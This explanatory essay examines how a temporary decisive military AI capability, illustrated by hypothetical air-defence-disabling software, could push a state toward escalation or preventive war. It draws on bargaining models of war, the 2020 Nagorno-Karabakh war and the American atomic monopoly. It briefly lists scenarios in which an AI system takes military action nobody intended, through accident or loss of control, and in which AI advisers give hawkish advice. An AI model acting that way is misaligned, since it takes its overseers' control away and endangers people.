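# How a decisive military AI capability affects escalation in armed conflict

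## What counts as a decisive capability and as escalation

Military escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a significant limit. Strategists began to study it systematically during the Cold War, when they feared a limited clash between the United States and the Soviet Union would grow into a nuclear war. A newer concern is that one side in a war might gain an AI system good enough to decide its outcome.

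Suppose a state at war acquires software that finds and disables its opponent's air defences. The software identifies radars and missile batteries from satellite images and intercepted signals, then breaks into the network that connects them. While it works, the state's aircraft can fly over the opponent's territory at little risk. It may not work for long, and the state expects its opponent to build or steal the same software within months.

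The holder can now bomb targets that it used to leave alone because the defences around them were too strong, but it may choose not to. The opponent can either accept defeat or hit back with weapons or in places that it has so far avoided. The new capability also consists partly of computer files, which, unlike a bomber, a thief can copy, and this may affect whether the conflict escalates.

The example is invented, but governments already use cyber operations in military campaigns. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) note in their introduction to a journal roundtable on emerging technologies and nuclear stability that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 operation against Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026.

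### What makes an act escalatory

*Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Army, uses a definition from earlier work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A conflict has escalated only when at least one of the parties believes that it has changed significantly. A tenth bombing raid that resembles the previous nine would not count as escalation, but a first raid on the capital probably would, even if the aircraft dropped fewer bombs. Because the threshold depends on what each side believes, the two sides may disagree about where it lies.

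A conflict escalates when it becomes more intense, through more attacks, new kinds of target or new kinds of weapon. It also escalates when fighting spreads to a neighbouring country, or when a side expands its aims, for example if a government that wanted one province starts to demand the enemy's surrender. The holder of the air-defence software would escalate in all three ways if it sent bombers to the enemy capital through a neutral country and announced that it would stop only when the enemy government fell.

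Researchers also classify escalation by how it happens. Deliberate escalation occurs when a government knowingly crosses a limit. Often it wants the military result, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to cripple the British economy. Sometimes it wants the shock, as when the United States stepped up its bombing of North Vietnam in the 1960s mainly to warn Hanoi that the war would become too destructive to continue.

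Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the opponent to see the act as crossing a limit. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target because they suited the job. Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles in the campaign as a major escalation. A case in late 1950 had far worse consequences. As United Nations forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border, American officials considered and dismissed the possibility that China would enter the war, which it then did. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu river, on the border, had provoked Beijing, but later research in Chinese records suggests that China's limit was the 38th parallel, the old line between the two Koreas, which was already far to the south of the advancing troops.

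Accidental escalation starts with an unintended event, such as a bomb malfunctioning and hitting the wrong building, or a targeting program misidentifying a civilian airport's radar as military.

These kinds of escalation need different remedies. A threat can stop deliberate escalation, but it does little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the people responsible do not realise that they are making a choice. They need information about the opponent's limits. Preventing accidental escalation requires training and strict rules for the forces. When a weapon is new, good information about the opponent's limits may not exist, because the opponent itself may not know how it will react to, for example, an attack on its air-defence network until the attack comes.

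### Ladders, limits and the means of attack

The best-known picture of escalation is a ladder. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, drew one with 44 rungs in *On Escalation* (1965), from the early signs of a crisis to all-out nuclear war. Most of the rungs involve nuclear weapons. A state that could win on every rung would have what strategists call escalation dominance, because its opponent could not avoid defeat by moving the war to a different level. The air-defence software does not give its holder escalation dominance, because the holder wins on only one rung and the opponent can look for another on which it would do better.

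Mazarr and colleagues think the escalation ladder is a misleading metaphor. It implies that both sides see the same rungs in the same order and agree on which one they are standing. It also makes escalation look easier to control than it is, because climbing a ladder takes deliberate effort, while escalation can be accidental.

Thomas Schelling, an economist whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) shaped Cold War strategy, studied how enemies who hardly talk to each other keep a war limited. He argued that they settle on lines both can recognise without negotiating, such as a river, a border, or the difference between conventional and nuclear explosives. They can settle on "no gas" but not on "a little gas", because they would never agree on how much is a little. Such lines are hard to draw for software, because the people who run a radar network may be unable to tell an intruder who is only watching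 it from one who is about to switch it off.

In *Evaluating Escalation*, Lin-Greenberg (2023) asked foreign-policy experts from several countries how new means of using force compare with older ones. Earlier studies had tended to compare a single new technology with "traditional" forces. He ranks the means of using force by how physically present and how visible they are, and finds that more present and visible actions rank higher on the escalation ladder. By that ranking, a cyberattack that disables a radar would rank below a bombing of that radar by a crewed aircraft.

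Lin-Greenberg has since made a similar case in a book on drones. He told MIT News that a state is less likely to retaliate when it loses a drone, because no person has been lost. A reviewer writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo picks out two pieces of evidence from the book. Surveyed officers were five times more likely to shoot down an uncrewed aircraft than an equally threatening crewed one. In February 2018, Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences after losing a crewed F-16, even though the pilot survived. But the reviewer objects that the book collects its evidence one incident at a time. If incidents become more frequent and each provokes less retaliation, total violence could rise or fall, and Lin-Greenberg doesn't work out which.

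That objection applies equally to software. If governments come to regard attacks by code as mild, they may launch more of them.

Ranking attacks by their means also leaves out their effects. An opponent whose air defences have just stopped working will think mostly about what is coming next. Mazarr and colleagues list kinds of act that tend to produce escalation, and define them mainly by their effects. These include bringing a new capability into the contest, changing its course so that the opponent now expects to lose, giving someone a reason to strike first, and opening a temporary window in which one side is exposed. The air-defence software fits all of these. The list is only a guide, since it rests on the researchers' own judgement of six historical cases and the theoretical literature, and they finished the work in July 2023. Still, it suggests that Lin-Greenberg's ranking will hold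 best for small attacks. When an intrusion strips a country of its defences in the middle of a war, that country is unlikely to respond much more mildly because nobody saw it happen.

### Deterrence

Deterrence might hold either side back. It means preventing an act by making the side considering it expect more harm than gain. Deterrence by punishment relies on a threat to hurt the attacker afterwards. The opponent in the example might threaten to hit the holder's power stations with missiles if the holder raids its cities. Deterrence by denial relies on a defence that would defeat the attack. The opponent might put out decoy radars, or run some of its missile batteries without a network connection, so that the holder could no longer count on its aircraft getting through.

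Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) follows Schelling on what a threat needs to work. The adversary must understand the threat, believe it, and value what would be harmed. It must also believe that it will be safe if it holds back. People often forget this last condition, but without it the adversary sees no benefit in restraint.

AI makes several of these conditions harder to meet. A government that wants to frighten its opponent with secret software has a strong reason not to show it. If a government hands decisions to AI agents, or builds a system that retaliates too fast for anyone to stop it, the opponent has less reason to trust its promise of restraint. But AI could also strengthen deterrence by improving intelligence analysis, which could help each side read the other's intentions correctly. Lonergan does not expect AI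 to have a uniform effect on deterrence, which seems right because people use "military AI" to mean so many different things.

Nuclear weapons provide the most extreme threat of punishment. A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces could survive an attack and still retaliate, for example because it keeps missiles on submarines or mobile launchers. Trinkunas and Lin call it strategic stability when rivals deter each other and neither has a rational incentive to use nuclear weapons during a conflict. Against an opponent with a second-strike capability, the air-defence software might win the air war without letting its holder dictate peace terms. To do that, it would have to be part of a much larger operation, a disarming strike that also eliminated the opponent's nuclear forces.

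### Three meanings of "decisive"

Writers on AI and war use "decisive" for capabilities of very different scale, and confusing them causes a good deal of disagreement.

A capability may be decisive in the modest sense that it decides a battle, and most claims about present-day military AI are of this kind. Lonergan sorts current and near-term uses into intelligence analysis, support for commanders' decisions, AI built into weapons such as drones, and cyber operations. Any of these might win an engagement. She also stresses that AI is not itself a weapon and resembles electricity more than the atomic bomb, because it improves many other things that armed forces do. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, whom she cites, expect it to help most with planning, organisation and logistics, and not to replace human judgement in the confusion of combat.

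A capability may also decide a war. From here on, "decisive capability" means one that would let its holder win the war, or dictate how it ends, if used before the opponent adapts. Whether the air-defence software qualifies depends on the opponent. A small country with a few essential bridges and power stations might have to give in within days, but North Vietnam did not give in to a long and intensifying American bombing campaign. Germany expected its submarines to knock Britain out of the First World War, but Britain fought on, and the campaign helped to bring the United States into the war against Germany. Governments have been wrong before about whether a capability would be decisive, and they can prove that it is only by using it.

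The most serious claims about decisive AI capabilities concern nuclear forces. Trinkunas and Lin describe how widespread sensors, AI that processes their data, and precise conventional missiles might together put mobile nuclear launchers at risk. If that worked, it could decide a war even against a nuclear power.

In the most ambitious sense, a decisive capability lets its holder dominate every rival at once, which writers on AI usually call a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) traces this idea through the statements of AI researchers and company heads, and calls it the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect AI systems to eventually do most of the work of AI research. Progress would then depend on how good the best systems already are, so the leader would pull further ahead and even a small lead would become impossible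 to close. The leader would then use its systems to design and produce weapons, from vast drone swarms to missile defences that could stop a nuclear attack. It would eventually be able to disarm all its opponents easily, or make them submit by threatening to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, thinks a lead of only months could be enough.

There are two main ways to reject this view. Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others. Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept the forecast of rapid progress but deny that anyone will control the result. A more practical objection is that building a very capable AI system does not put it into military use. Lonergan warns against assuming that armed forces will adopt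 a capability effectively as soon as someone has developed it.

AI could decide a war even if it never lets one state dominate the world, because a state at war needs to beat only one opponent this year. The dominance doctrine also requires a lead that grows, whereas the holder of the air-defence software is under pressure to act because it expects to lose its lead.

### What the opponent would have to copy

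How long a lead lasts depends on the capability's components. Lonergan names algorithms, data and computing power as three components of advanced AI tools. An armed force needs more than these to use such a tool in a war, so the table applies a fuller list to the air-defence example.

| Component | What it does | Can the opponent copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Store, as numbers, what the AI model has learned about radars and networks | Yes, as a file |
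| Code | Feeds sensor data to the model and turns its output into attacks | Yes, as files |
| Data | Record how the enemy's radars transmit and how its network fits together | Yes, but they describe one particular enemy and go out of date |
| Chips | Run the model and retrain it when the enemy changes its defences | No; it has to buy or make them |
| Trained people | Check the results, repair faults and adapt the system | No; it has to recruit or train them |
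| Sensors and weapons | Locate the radars, then exploit the gap in the defences | No; it has to build or buy them |

A model's weights are the most valuable part to steal, because anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. With most earlier weapons, a thief who had the blueprints still faced years of manufacturing. Private companies do most of the leading AI development, so the weights may be on a company's servers rather than in a military base.

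Even a perfect copy would not make the two sides equal. The holder trained its software on the opponent's air defences, so an opponent that stole it would have a tool for attacking its own radars. To use the software against the holder, the opponent would need recordings of the holder's radars, time on suitable chips to retrain the model, and aircraft able to exploit an opening in the holder's defences. But it could almost immediately run the stolen model against its own network, see which batteries the model finds and which it misses, and rearrange its defences accordingly. The holder could therefore lose its advantage well before the opponent gained one.

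## Why a passing advantage favours fighting and a lasting one favours demands

A state that can switch off its opponent's air defences could tell the opponent what its bombers can now do and demand a disputed province in return for not bombing its cities. If the opponent gives way, the state gains the province without losing any aircraft, and the opponent keeps its power stations. A military advantage lets one side demand more, but it does not by itself explain why the two sides would fight.

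In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why two sides would fight when both know beforehand that war will bring them losses and both would do better to agree on a division. He illustrated this with two people dividing $100. Either can refuse to bargain and start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, $50 minus the $20 cost, so any split that leaves both with more than $30 is better for both.

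Now suppose the stake is a territory worth 1, and p is the holder's chance of winning a war for all of it. The war would cost the holder cA and the opponent cB, each measured relative to how much that side values the territory, so a state that cares little about the territory has a high cost even if few of its soldiers would die. Fighting is worth p − cA to the holder and 1 − p − cB to the opponent. The holder will accept any share above p − cA, and the opponent will let it have any share below p + cB. Both sides prefer any share between these limits to war. The range is cA + cB wide, so it exists as long as fighting costs either side anything.

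Suppose each side's cost of fighting is 0.1. With an even chance of winning, the holder could get a share between 0.4 and 0.6 in a settlement. If the software raises its chance to 0.8, the range moves up to between 0.7 and 0.9 and stays the same width. The opponent has to give up much more, but it would do even worse by fighting. A holder with a lasting advantage, meaning a lead it expects to keep for as long as the dispute matters, can collect the larger share every year. It therefore has good reason to make demands and little reason to fight.

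### Why a deal can still fail

Fearon found two main ways in which sensible governments might miss a deal that both prefer to war. In one, each knows something the other does not and has a motive to lie about it. Suppose the opponent has never seen the software work and still thinks the odds are even. It will concede at most 0.6, while the holder, who knows that its real chance is 0.8, wants at least 0.7. The holder could explain what the software does, but Fearon points out that a government that explains how it plans to win may spoil its chance of winning. Here, the opponent would repair its network. A capability that works only while it is secret is therefore hard to bargain with, however long the secret might last.

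The other way is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. States have no court or police force above them to enforce their promises.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that researchers had paid too much attention to what rivals don't know about each other and too little to whether they can trust each other to keep a deal. If ignorance were the only problem, governments would become less likely to fight as they learned more about each other. Powell's counterexample is Britain before the Second World War, which made concessions while its leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted and went to war after they had become fairly confident of the answer. He also cites Fearon's later work on civil wars, in which the fighters usually understand each other's strength and determination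 after a few years but keep fighting. Commitment problems therefore deserve particular attention in a war already under way, although a secret new capability would make the two sides' estimates diverge again.

The commitment problem that matters most here comes from a shift in power. A state that expects its opponent to be stronger later may launch a preventive attack now. Fearon thinks the declining state is more likely to fear the peace it will have to accept once its rival is strong than to fear an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but with control of enough Gulf oil it could have driven a much harder bargain.

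Powell worked out when such a shift makes every deal fail. The side that is weak today has to offer the side that is strong today enough to keep it from fighting. It can hand over everything it has immediately, but it cannot credibly promise to remain generous after it has grown strong, because by then it could get more by fighting. No offer is good enough if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides together would lose by fighting, so both the size and the speed of the shift matter. In one version of his model, a sudden shift of 30 percentage points in the odds of victory is sure to cause a war between patient governments if fighting would destroy less than about 23 percent of the territory's value.

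The benefit of surprise can also make promises unreliable. If attacking first greatly improves a state's chance of winning, it may be unable to trust any agreement, because each side will be tempted to break it by striking. This rules out every stable deal only if the gain from striking first exceeds what the two sides would together lose by fighting. Fearon doubted that this happens often. European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first in July 1914, yet they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thought the advantage of surprise was more likely to narrow the range of workable deals and so make other problems harder to solve.

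### The holder's choice in numbers

The holder of the air-defence software has a passing advantage, a lead it expects to lose as the opponent copies or counters the software. Powell's reasoning applies directly to this case. In the simplified illustration below, time is divided into rounds, and the two sides bargain over the territory in each round.

If the holder fights to a finish now, it wins with probability p1, and the winner keeps the whole territory from then on. The war also does lasting damage that leaves the holder worse off by cA in every round. Fighting is therefore worth p1 − cA per round.

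If the holder bargains, the most it can get this round is everything, or 1. By the next round the opponent has copied the software, and the holder's chance of winning a war has dropped to p2. The opponent could then get 1 − p2 − cB by fighting and will not settle for less, so the holder can get at most p2 + cB in every later round.

To compare these, the holder has to decide how much the future matters. Call the weight d. If d is 0.9, a gain next round is worth 90 percent of the same gain now. The present round then makes up a share 1 − d of the value of all rounds together, and the later rounds make up the remaining d. So even if the opponent concedes everything this round, the holder prefers to fight when

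p1 − cA > (1 − d) + d(p2 + cB)

The table shows this calculation for a holder with a 0.8 chance of winning if it fought today, where d is 0.9 and the opponent's cost is 0.1.

| Situation | Value of fighting | Most that bargaining can be worth | What the holder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent copies the software by next round (p2 = 0.5); war costs the holder 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 | Fights |
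| The opponent never copies it (p2 = 0.8); war costs the holder 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 | Bargains |
| The opponent copies it by next round (p2 = 0.5); war costs the holder 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 | Bargains |

If an opponent is about to copy a state's military AI software, the state will attack even when offered the entire territory, because it does not expect to keep what it is given. If the lead is permanent, the same state with the same chance of winning prefers bargaining by a wide margin.

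If a rival copies only part of the capability, that might not be enough to cause a war. With both costs at 0.1, the holder fights only if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 0.57.

The advantage also has to fall quickly for the holder to prefer fighting. Suppose its chance of winning slips from 0.8 to 0.7, then to 0.6, and reaches 0.5 only in the fourth round. The opponent can now hand over everything for three rounds, which makes bargaining worth about 0.71 to the holder, slightly more than fighting. But if the lead stays intact for three rounds and then disappears all at once, fighting in the third round is worth 0.70 and bargaining 0.64, so the holder will attack then if it has not already done so.

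This difference could matter for software, because an opponent that steals the finished model might undo most of the holder's lead in a single step.

### Where the illustration is fragile

Its most doubtful assumption is that victory settles the dispute for good. Fearon makes the same assumption in his model of preventive war, where the winner imposes its preferred outcome in all later periods. In real wars, losers rearm, and some copy the winner's weapons after the war instead of before it.

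The result of the war may hold only for a while, after which the two sides return to the bargain they would have reached anyway, with 0.6 for the holder. In that case, with the numbers for an opponent that is about to copy the software, the result would have to last at least twelve rounds to make fighting worthwhile. A holder that only bombs some air defences and then withdraws is unlikely to get a result that lasts that long. If it fights at all, it has reason to aim for a more durable gain, such as taking ground that is easier to defend than to retake, or bringing down the government that would have copied the software. A passing advantage may therefore tempt its holder into a large escalation even when a small one would be pointless.

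Whether the costs of war recur matters almost as much. In the table, doubling the holder's cost prevents the war only because the damage recurs in every round. Fearon's version counts the costs of a war once. If the holder bears its cost of 0.2 only in the first round, and the opponent also bears its cost only once, fighting is worth 0.78 and bargaining at most 0.56, so the holder attacks. Spent missiles are a one-time cost and will do little to deter a government that expects to gain a province forever. Ruined cities and a hostile population next door are closer to recurring costs.

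Nuclear retaliation would do so much damage that the way of counting hardly matters. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed opponent. Even with swarms of excellent drones, it would be dangerous to invade a state that can destroy some of the attacker's cities. In the terms used here, AI might push p1 close to 1 and the holder would still not fight, because cA would be larger than anything it could win. His conclusion depends on the opponent's weapons surviving a first attack, which he expects them to do.

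The table is too favourable to peace in one respect. It assumes that once the opponent has caught up, the holder still gets the best terms the opponent would accept. If the opponent instead got the best terms the holder would accept, a holder facing a war cost of 0.2 could expect only 0.3 in later rounds. Bargaining would then be worth at most 0.37, compared with 0.60 for fighting. A permanent lead would still favour bargaining under this assumption, but only narrowly, by 0.73 to 0.70.

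The holder must also believe it knows how fast the opponent will catch up. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, lists the pace at which AI capabilities spread among the important open questions. None of the senior figures in American national security interviewed for the paper was confident of predicting how AI would affect it. In the illustration, doubt about how fast the opponent will catch up favours peace. Suppose the opponent will either copy the software by next round or never manage it. With both costs at 0.1, the holder attacks only if it thinks the chance of copying is above about 78 percent. At even odds, it does better to take the concession and wait. In reality, an opponent that fails this year can try again next year, so waiting is riskier than this calculation implies.

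The opponent might try to solve the problem by promising not to copy the capability. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to limit its own growth in power if this saves it from attack. A state whose power comes from land or ships can hand some of them over, but it is hard to see how it could prove that it had not kept a copy of a file. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why inspections would be difficult even if both sides wanted them. Military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors could tell the two uses apart only by looking into a country's military and economic secrets.

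A lasting lead can also result in war. Powell describes a separate mechanism in which a state fights because it would otherwise have to pay for deterrence forever. If the holder can stay ahead only by outspending its opponent on chips and researchers every year, it may eventually decide that a war would be cheaper. The table leaves out the cost of maintaining a lead.

Even with better numbers, the condition would not reliably predict war. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient to explain it, so explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a coin landed heads. For example, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union after 1945, although it had an atomic monopoly that it expected to lose.

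### Six ways AI might lead to war

The passing advantage is only one route by which AI might tempt a state into war. Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, who all work at RAND, examined six in a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't". As RAND summarises the article, each depends on a condition:

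- AI gives a state a large military or economic advantage, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- Leaders expect a rival to gain such an advantage and consider attacking before it does.
- AI makes war much cheaper in lives and equipment, so that aggression looks easier.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders look for a foreign enemy to deflect the anger.
- An AI system takes military action that nobody intended, through an accident or a loss of control.
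- AI advisers give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

If Fearon's bargaining model is right, a military advantage on its own should mostly lead its holder to demand more. The advantage becomes much more dangerous if it is also temporary, or if the opponent does not believe in it. Fear of a rival's future advantage is also a commitment problem, and it can affect the weaker side as well as the side that now holds the advantage.

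Lowering the costs of war makes a passing advantage more tempting to use. With both costs at 0.1, as in the table, the holder would attack an opponent that was about to copy the software if it expected its own chance of winning to fall by 23 percentage points. If both costs were 0.05, an expected fall of 13 points would be enough. Uncrewed weapons could lower the holder's costs, but only the part that comes from losing soldiers.

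The model treats each state as a single actor, so it doesn't cover domestic upheaval. A leader who starts a war to stay in office may benefit from it while leaving the country worse off.

Burdette and his colleagues consider all six unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further checks. This judgement seems reasonable for states at peace, but it applies less well to states already at war. Their leaders have already failed to manage a crisis, and they are already suffering many of the losses that war brings. When the holder decides whether to fight to a finish, it weighs the additional losses, which may be much smaller than those from starting a war.

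### Azerbaijan in 2020

Azerbaijan's 2020 war is a useful test because a state reopened a frozen conflict soon after acquiring a new kind of weapon. Azerbaijan and Armenia had fought in the early 1990s over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders. The Armenian side won, and a 1994 ceasefire left it in control of most of the region and a belt of surrounding Azerbaijani districts. A quarter of a century of negotiation failed to change this.

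In September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces with armed drones it had recently bought from Turkey and with Israeli-made loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. It destroyed many Armenian air-defence systems, tanks and guns with these weapons. People flew the Turkish drones by remote control, so the war is evidence about how a state uses a new advantage, but not much evidence about AI itself.

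In six weeks Azerbaijan recaptured much of the surrounding belt and took Shusha, a hill town that overlooks the region's main city. Under a ceasefire that Russia brokered in November, Armenia gave up the rest of the belt. Azerbaijan stopped before taking all of Nagorno-Karabakh, and Russian peacekeepers moved into the part that Armenians still held.

A passing advantage could partly explain why Azerbaijan fought. Anyone with money can buy drones, and Armenia might have obtained better defences against them from Russia, its ally. Azerbaijan therefore had some reason to use its lead in drones while it lasted. But it also had wider, lasting advantages in its oil and gas revenue, much larger population and firm support from Turkey. These should have made it prefer to press its demands and wait.

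Azerbaijan had pressed its demands for years, and Armenia had refused. Fearon's other explanation, disagreement about relative strength, probably fits better. Armenian leaders remembered winning in 1994, and their side had held most of its ground in a four-day clash in 2016, so they could reasonably expect to hold out again. After six weeks of fighting, they gave up districts they had refused to cede for 26 years. If they had known in August 2020 how the war would go, they would have had good reason to settle.

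Drones were only part of Azerbaijan's success. It had spent heavily on its armed forces for years, and Turkey had helped to train them. Many of Armenia's air-defence systems were old Soviet designs. Infantry took the city of Shusha. The decision to attack also had political causes. Border clashes in July 2020 had killed an Azerbaijani general, and crowds in the capital had demanded war.

Azerbaijan probably stopped because continuing was about to become harder and riskier. Russia, which had troops in Armenia and a treaty obligation to defend it, was pressing for a ceasefire. Winter was coming in the mountains. Azerbaijan had also already won back most of the land it had lost, so it had less left to gain.

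Victory did not settle the dispute either. Armenia's success in 1994 lasted 26 years, longer than the twelve rounds in the calculation above if a round is a year, before Azerbaijan reversed it in 2020. Azerbaijan could stop fighting that year at little risk because its position was still improving. In September 2023, while Russia was preoccupied with its war in Ukraine, Azerbaijan attacked again and took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in about a day. Nearly all the Armenians who lived there fled.

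## Why states with the atomic bomb or nerve gas mostly held them back

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build one eventually. Such a temporary advantage can tempt a state to attack while it is ahead. The United States used the bomb on Japan within a month of first testing it. It did not use the bomb again during the years of confrontation with the Soviet Union that followed, or during three years of fighting in Korea.

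Germany also held back a new weapon. During the Second World War it made thousands of tonnes of nerve agents, which its enemies did not have, but it lost the war without using them in combat.

### From Hiroshima to the Berlin blockade

American scientists tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Holloway concludes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that President Truman mainly wanted to make Japan surrender, although he also believed that the bomb would help him deal with Stalin.

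Truman had little to fear from using the atomic bomb. Japan had none and could no longer do much harm to American territory by other means. American bombers had already burned most of Japan's large cities with incendiary bombs, so destroying a city did not cross a limit the United States was still observing.

Stalin saw the atomic bombing of Japan as a move against the Soviet Union. On 20 August 1945 he signed a decree that turned a small atomic project into a crash programme. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949, several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

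The American monopoly was also less formidable than it sounds, because the United States had very few bombs for most of it. The American figures below are official and come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Soviet figures are rougher estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of CNDP, an Indian disarmament group.

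| Year | American nuclear weapons | Soviet nuclear weapons (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |

Other compilations give higher figures. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* (Gartner) lists 110 American weapons for 1948 and 369 for 1950. But in both series the United States had at most a few dozen before 1948, and it built most of its early arsenal after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. Delivering the weapons was also a problem. The first delivery system was a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb (Norris, 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*).

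The first serious confrontation during the American atomic monopoly came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States and Britain supplied those sectors by air. In July Truman also sent B-29s to Europe, which Holloway calls the most overt use of the bomb in support of American foreign policy in this period. These B-29s lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs, but Truman meant them as a signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bombers may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes, but the airlift's success also gave him a simpler reason to give up.

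American planners doubted that the bomb would win a war against the Soviet Union. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces their thinking through a series of war plans. Pincher, drafted in 1946, called for an immediate atomic air offensive against Soviet industry and for American mobilisation for an invasion in case the bombing was not enough. In 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, received the Harmon Report, a study of the likely effects of an American atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might strengthen it.

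In the plan that the Joint Chiefs approved that December, the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe despite the bombing. The Western allies would try to hold Britain and North Africa, and would then have to fight their way back onto the continent much as they had in 1944. Holloway finds from fragmentary evidence that Soviet planners imagined a similar war. The bomb had helped to end the war with Japan within days, but neither side thought it would decide a war between them.

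### The Korean War

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 with Stalin's approval. An American-led United Nations force drove the invaders back and advanced into the North, and China had to decide whether to intervene. According to Holloway, Chinese leaders who opposed intervention feared that the United States would use the atomic bomb to avoid defeat. Those in favour argued that China's alliance with the Soviet Union would deter the United States, although the Soviet Union probably had only about five bombs at the time and no good way of delivering them to America.

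China's attack threw the United Nations force into retreat. On 30 November Truman gave reporters the impression that General Douglas MacArthur, his commander in Korea, might be free to use the bomb as he saw fit. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington for reassurance. Holloway does not think Truman ever seriously considered using the bomb. In April 1951 Truman sent bombers and nuclear weapons to the Pacific island of Guam in case the Soviet Union entered the war, and he withdrew them in July once armistice talks had begun.

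American officials studied the bomb's possible uses in Korea several times and kept finding the same problems. Korea had few good targets. An atomic bomb would do little damage to scattered Chinese and North Korean troops, and where the two armies were close together it might kill United Nations soldiers. China had better targets, but bombing them would widen a war that American officials wanted to contain. America's NATO allies strongly opposed using the bomb, and officials worried about how people in Asia would react if the United States dropped it on Asians again.

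Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, was more willing to consider using the bomb. In February he told the National Security Council that the United States should think about using tactical atomic weapons in Korea. In March he said that he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" around atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. His administration hinted that it might use these weapons and again sent some to Guam. The two sides signed an armistice in July, which Eisenhower later credited to his nuclear threat. Holloway, drawing on Russian archives that opened decades later, thinks Stalin's death in March mattered more.

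### The arguments for attacking first

While the American government held back in Berlin and Korea, some of its officials wanted it to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets could build a nuclear arsenal.

Advocates of preventive war believed that some atomic bombers would get through any defence, so the only way to stop them all was to destroy them on the ground or destroy the factories that made them. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy who builds a force intended to destroy the United States has already committed an act of war. On that view, an American attack on the force would be self-defence.

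A similar argument reached the White House through official channels. In 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll concluded that the United States had to be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage, and should revise its traditional idea of what counts as aggression. When the Joint Chiefs sent Truman the report, they marked these conclusions for his attention and did not try to discredit them. They said the decision was political and belonged to the president.

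The proposal mixed two kinds of attack: striking bombers that are about to take off, which is a response to an attack that has more or less begun, and preventive attack, which may come years earlier. The board wrote mostly about avoiding a surprise attack, but Anderson's definition of an act of war would have justified bombing a country for building a bomber factory.

Truman never accepted preventive war as policy. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the government disowned the remark. Soon afterwards the head of the air force removed Anderson from his post for recommending a preventive war in an interview. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". But Gentile thinks Truman was viewing the late 1940s through a theory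 of deterrence that Americans developed later, and that military planners at the time cared more about winning a war than deterring one.

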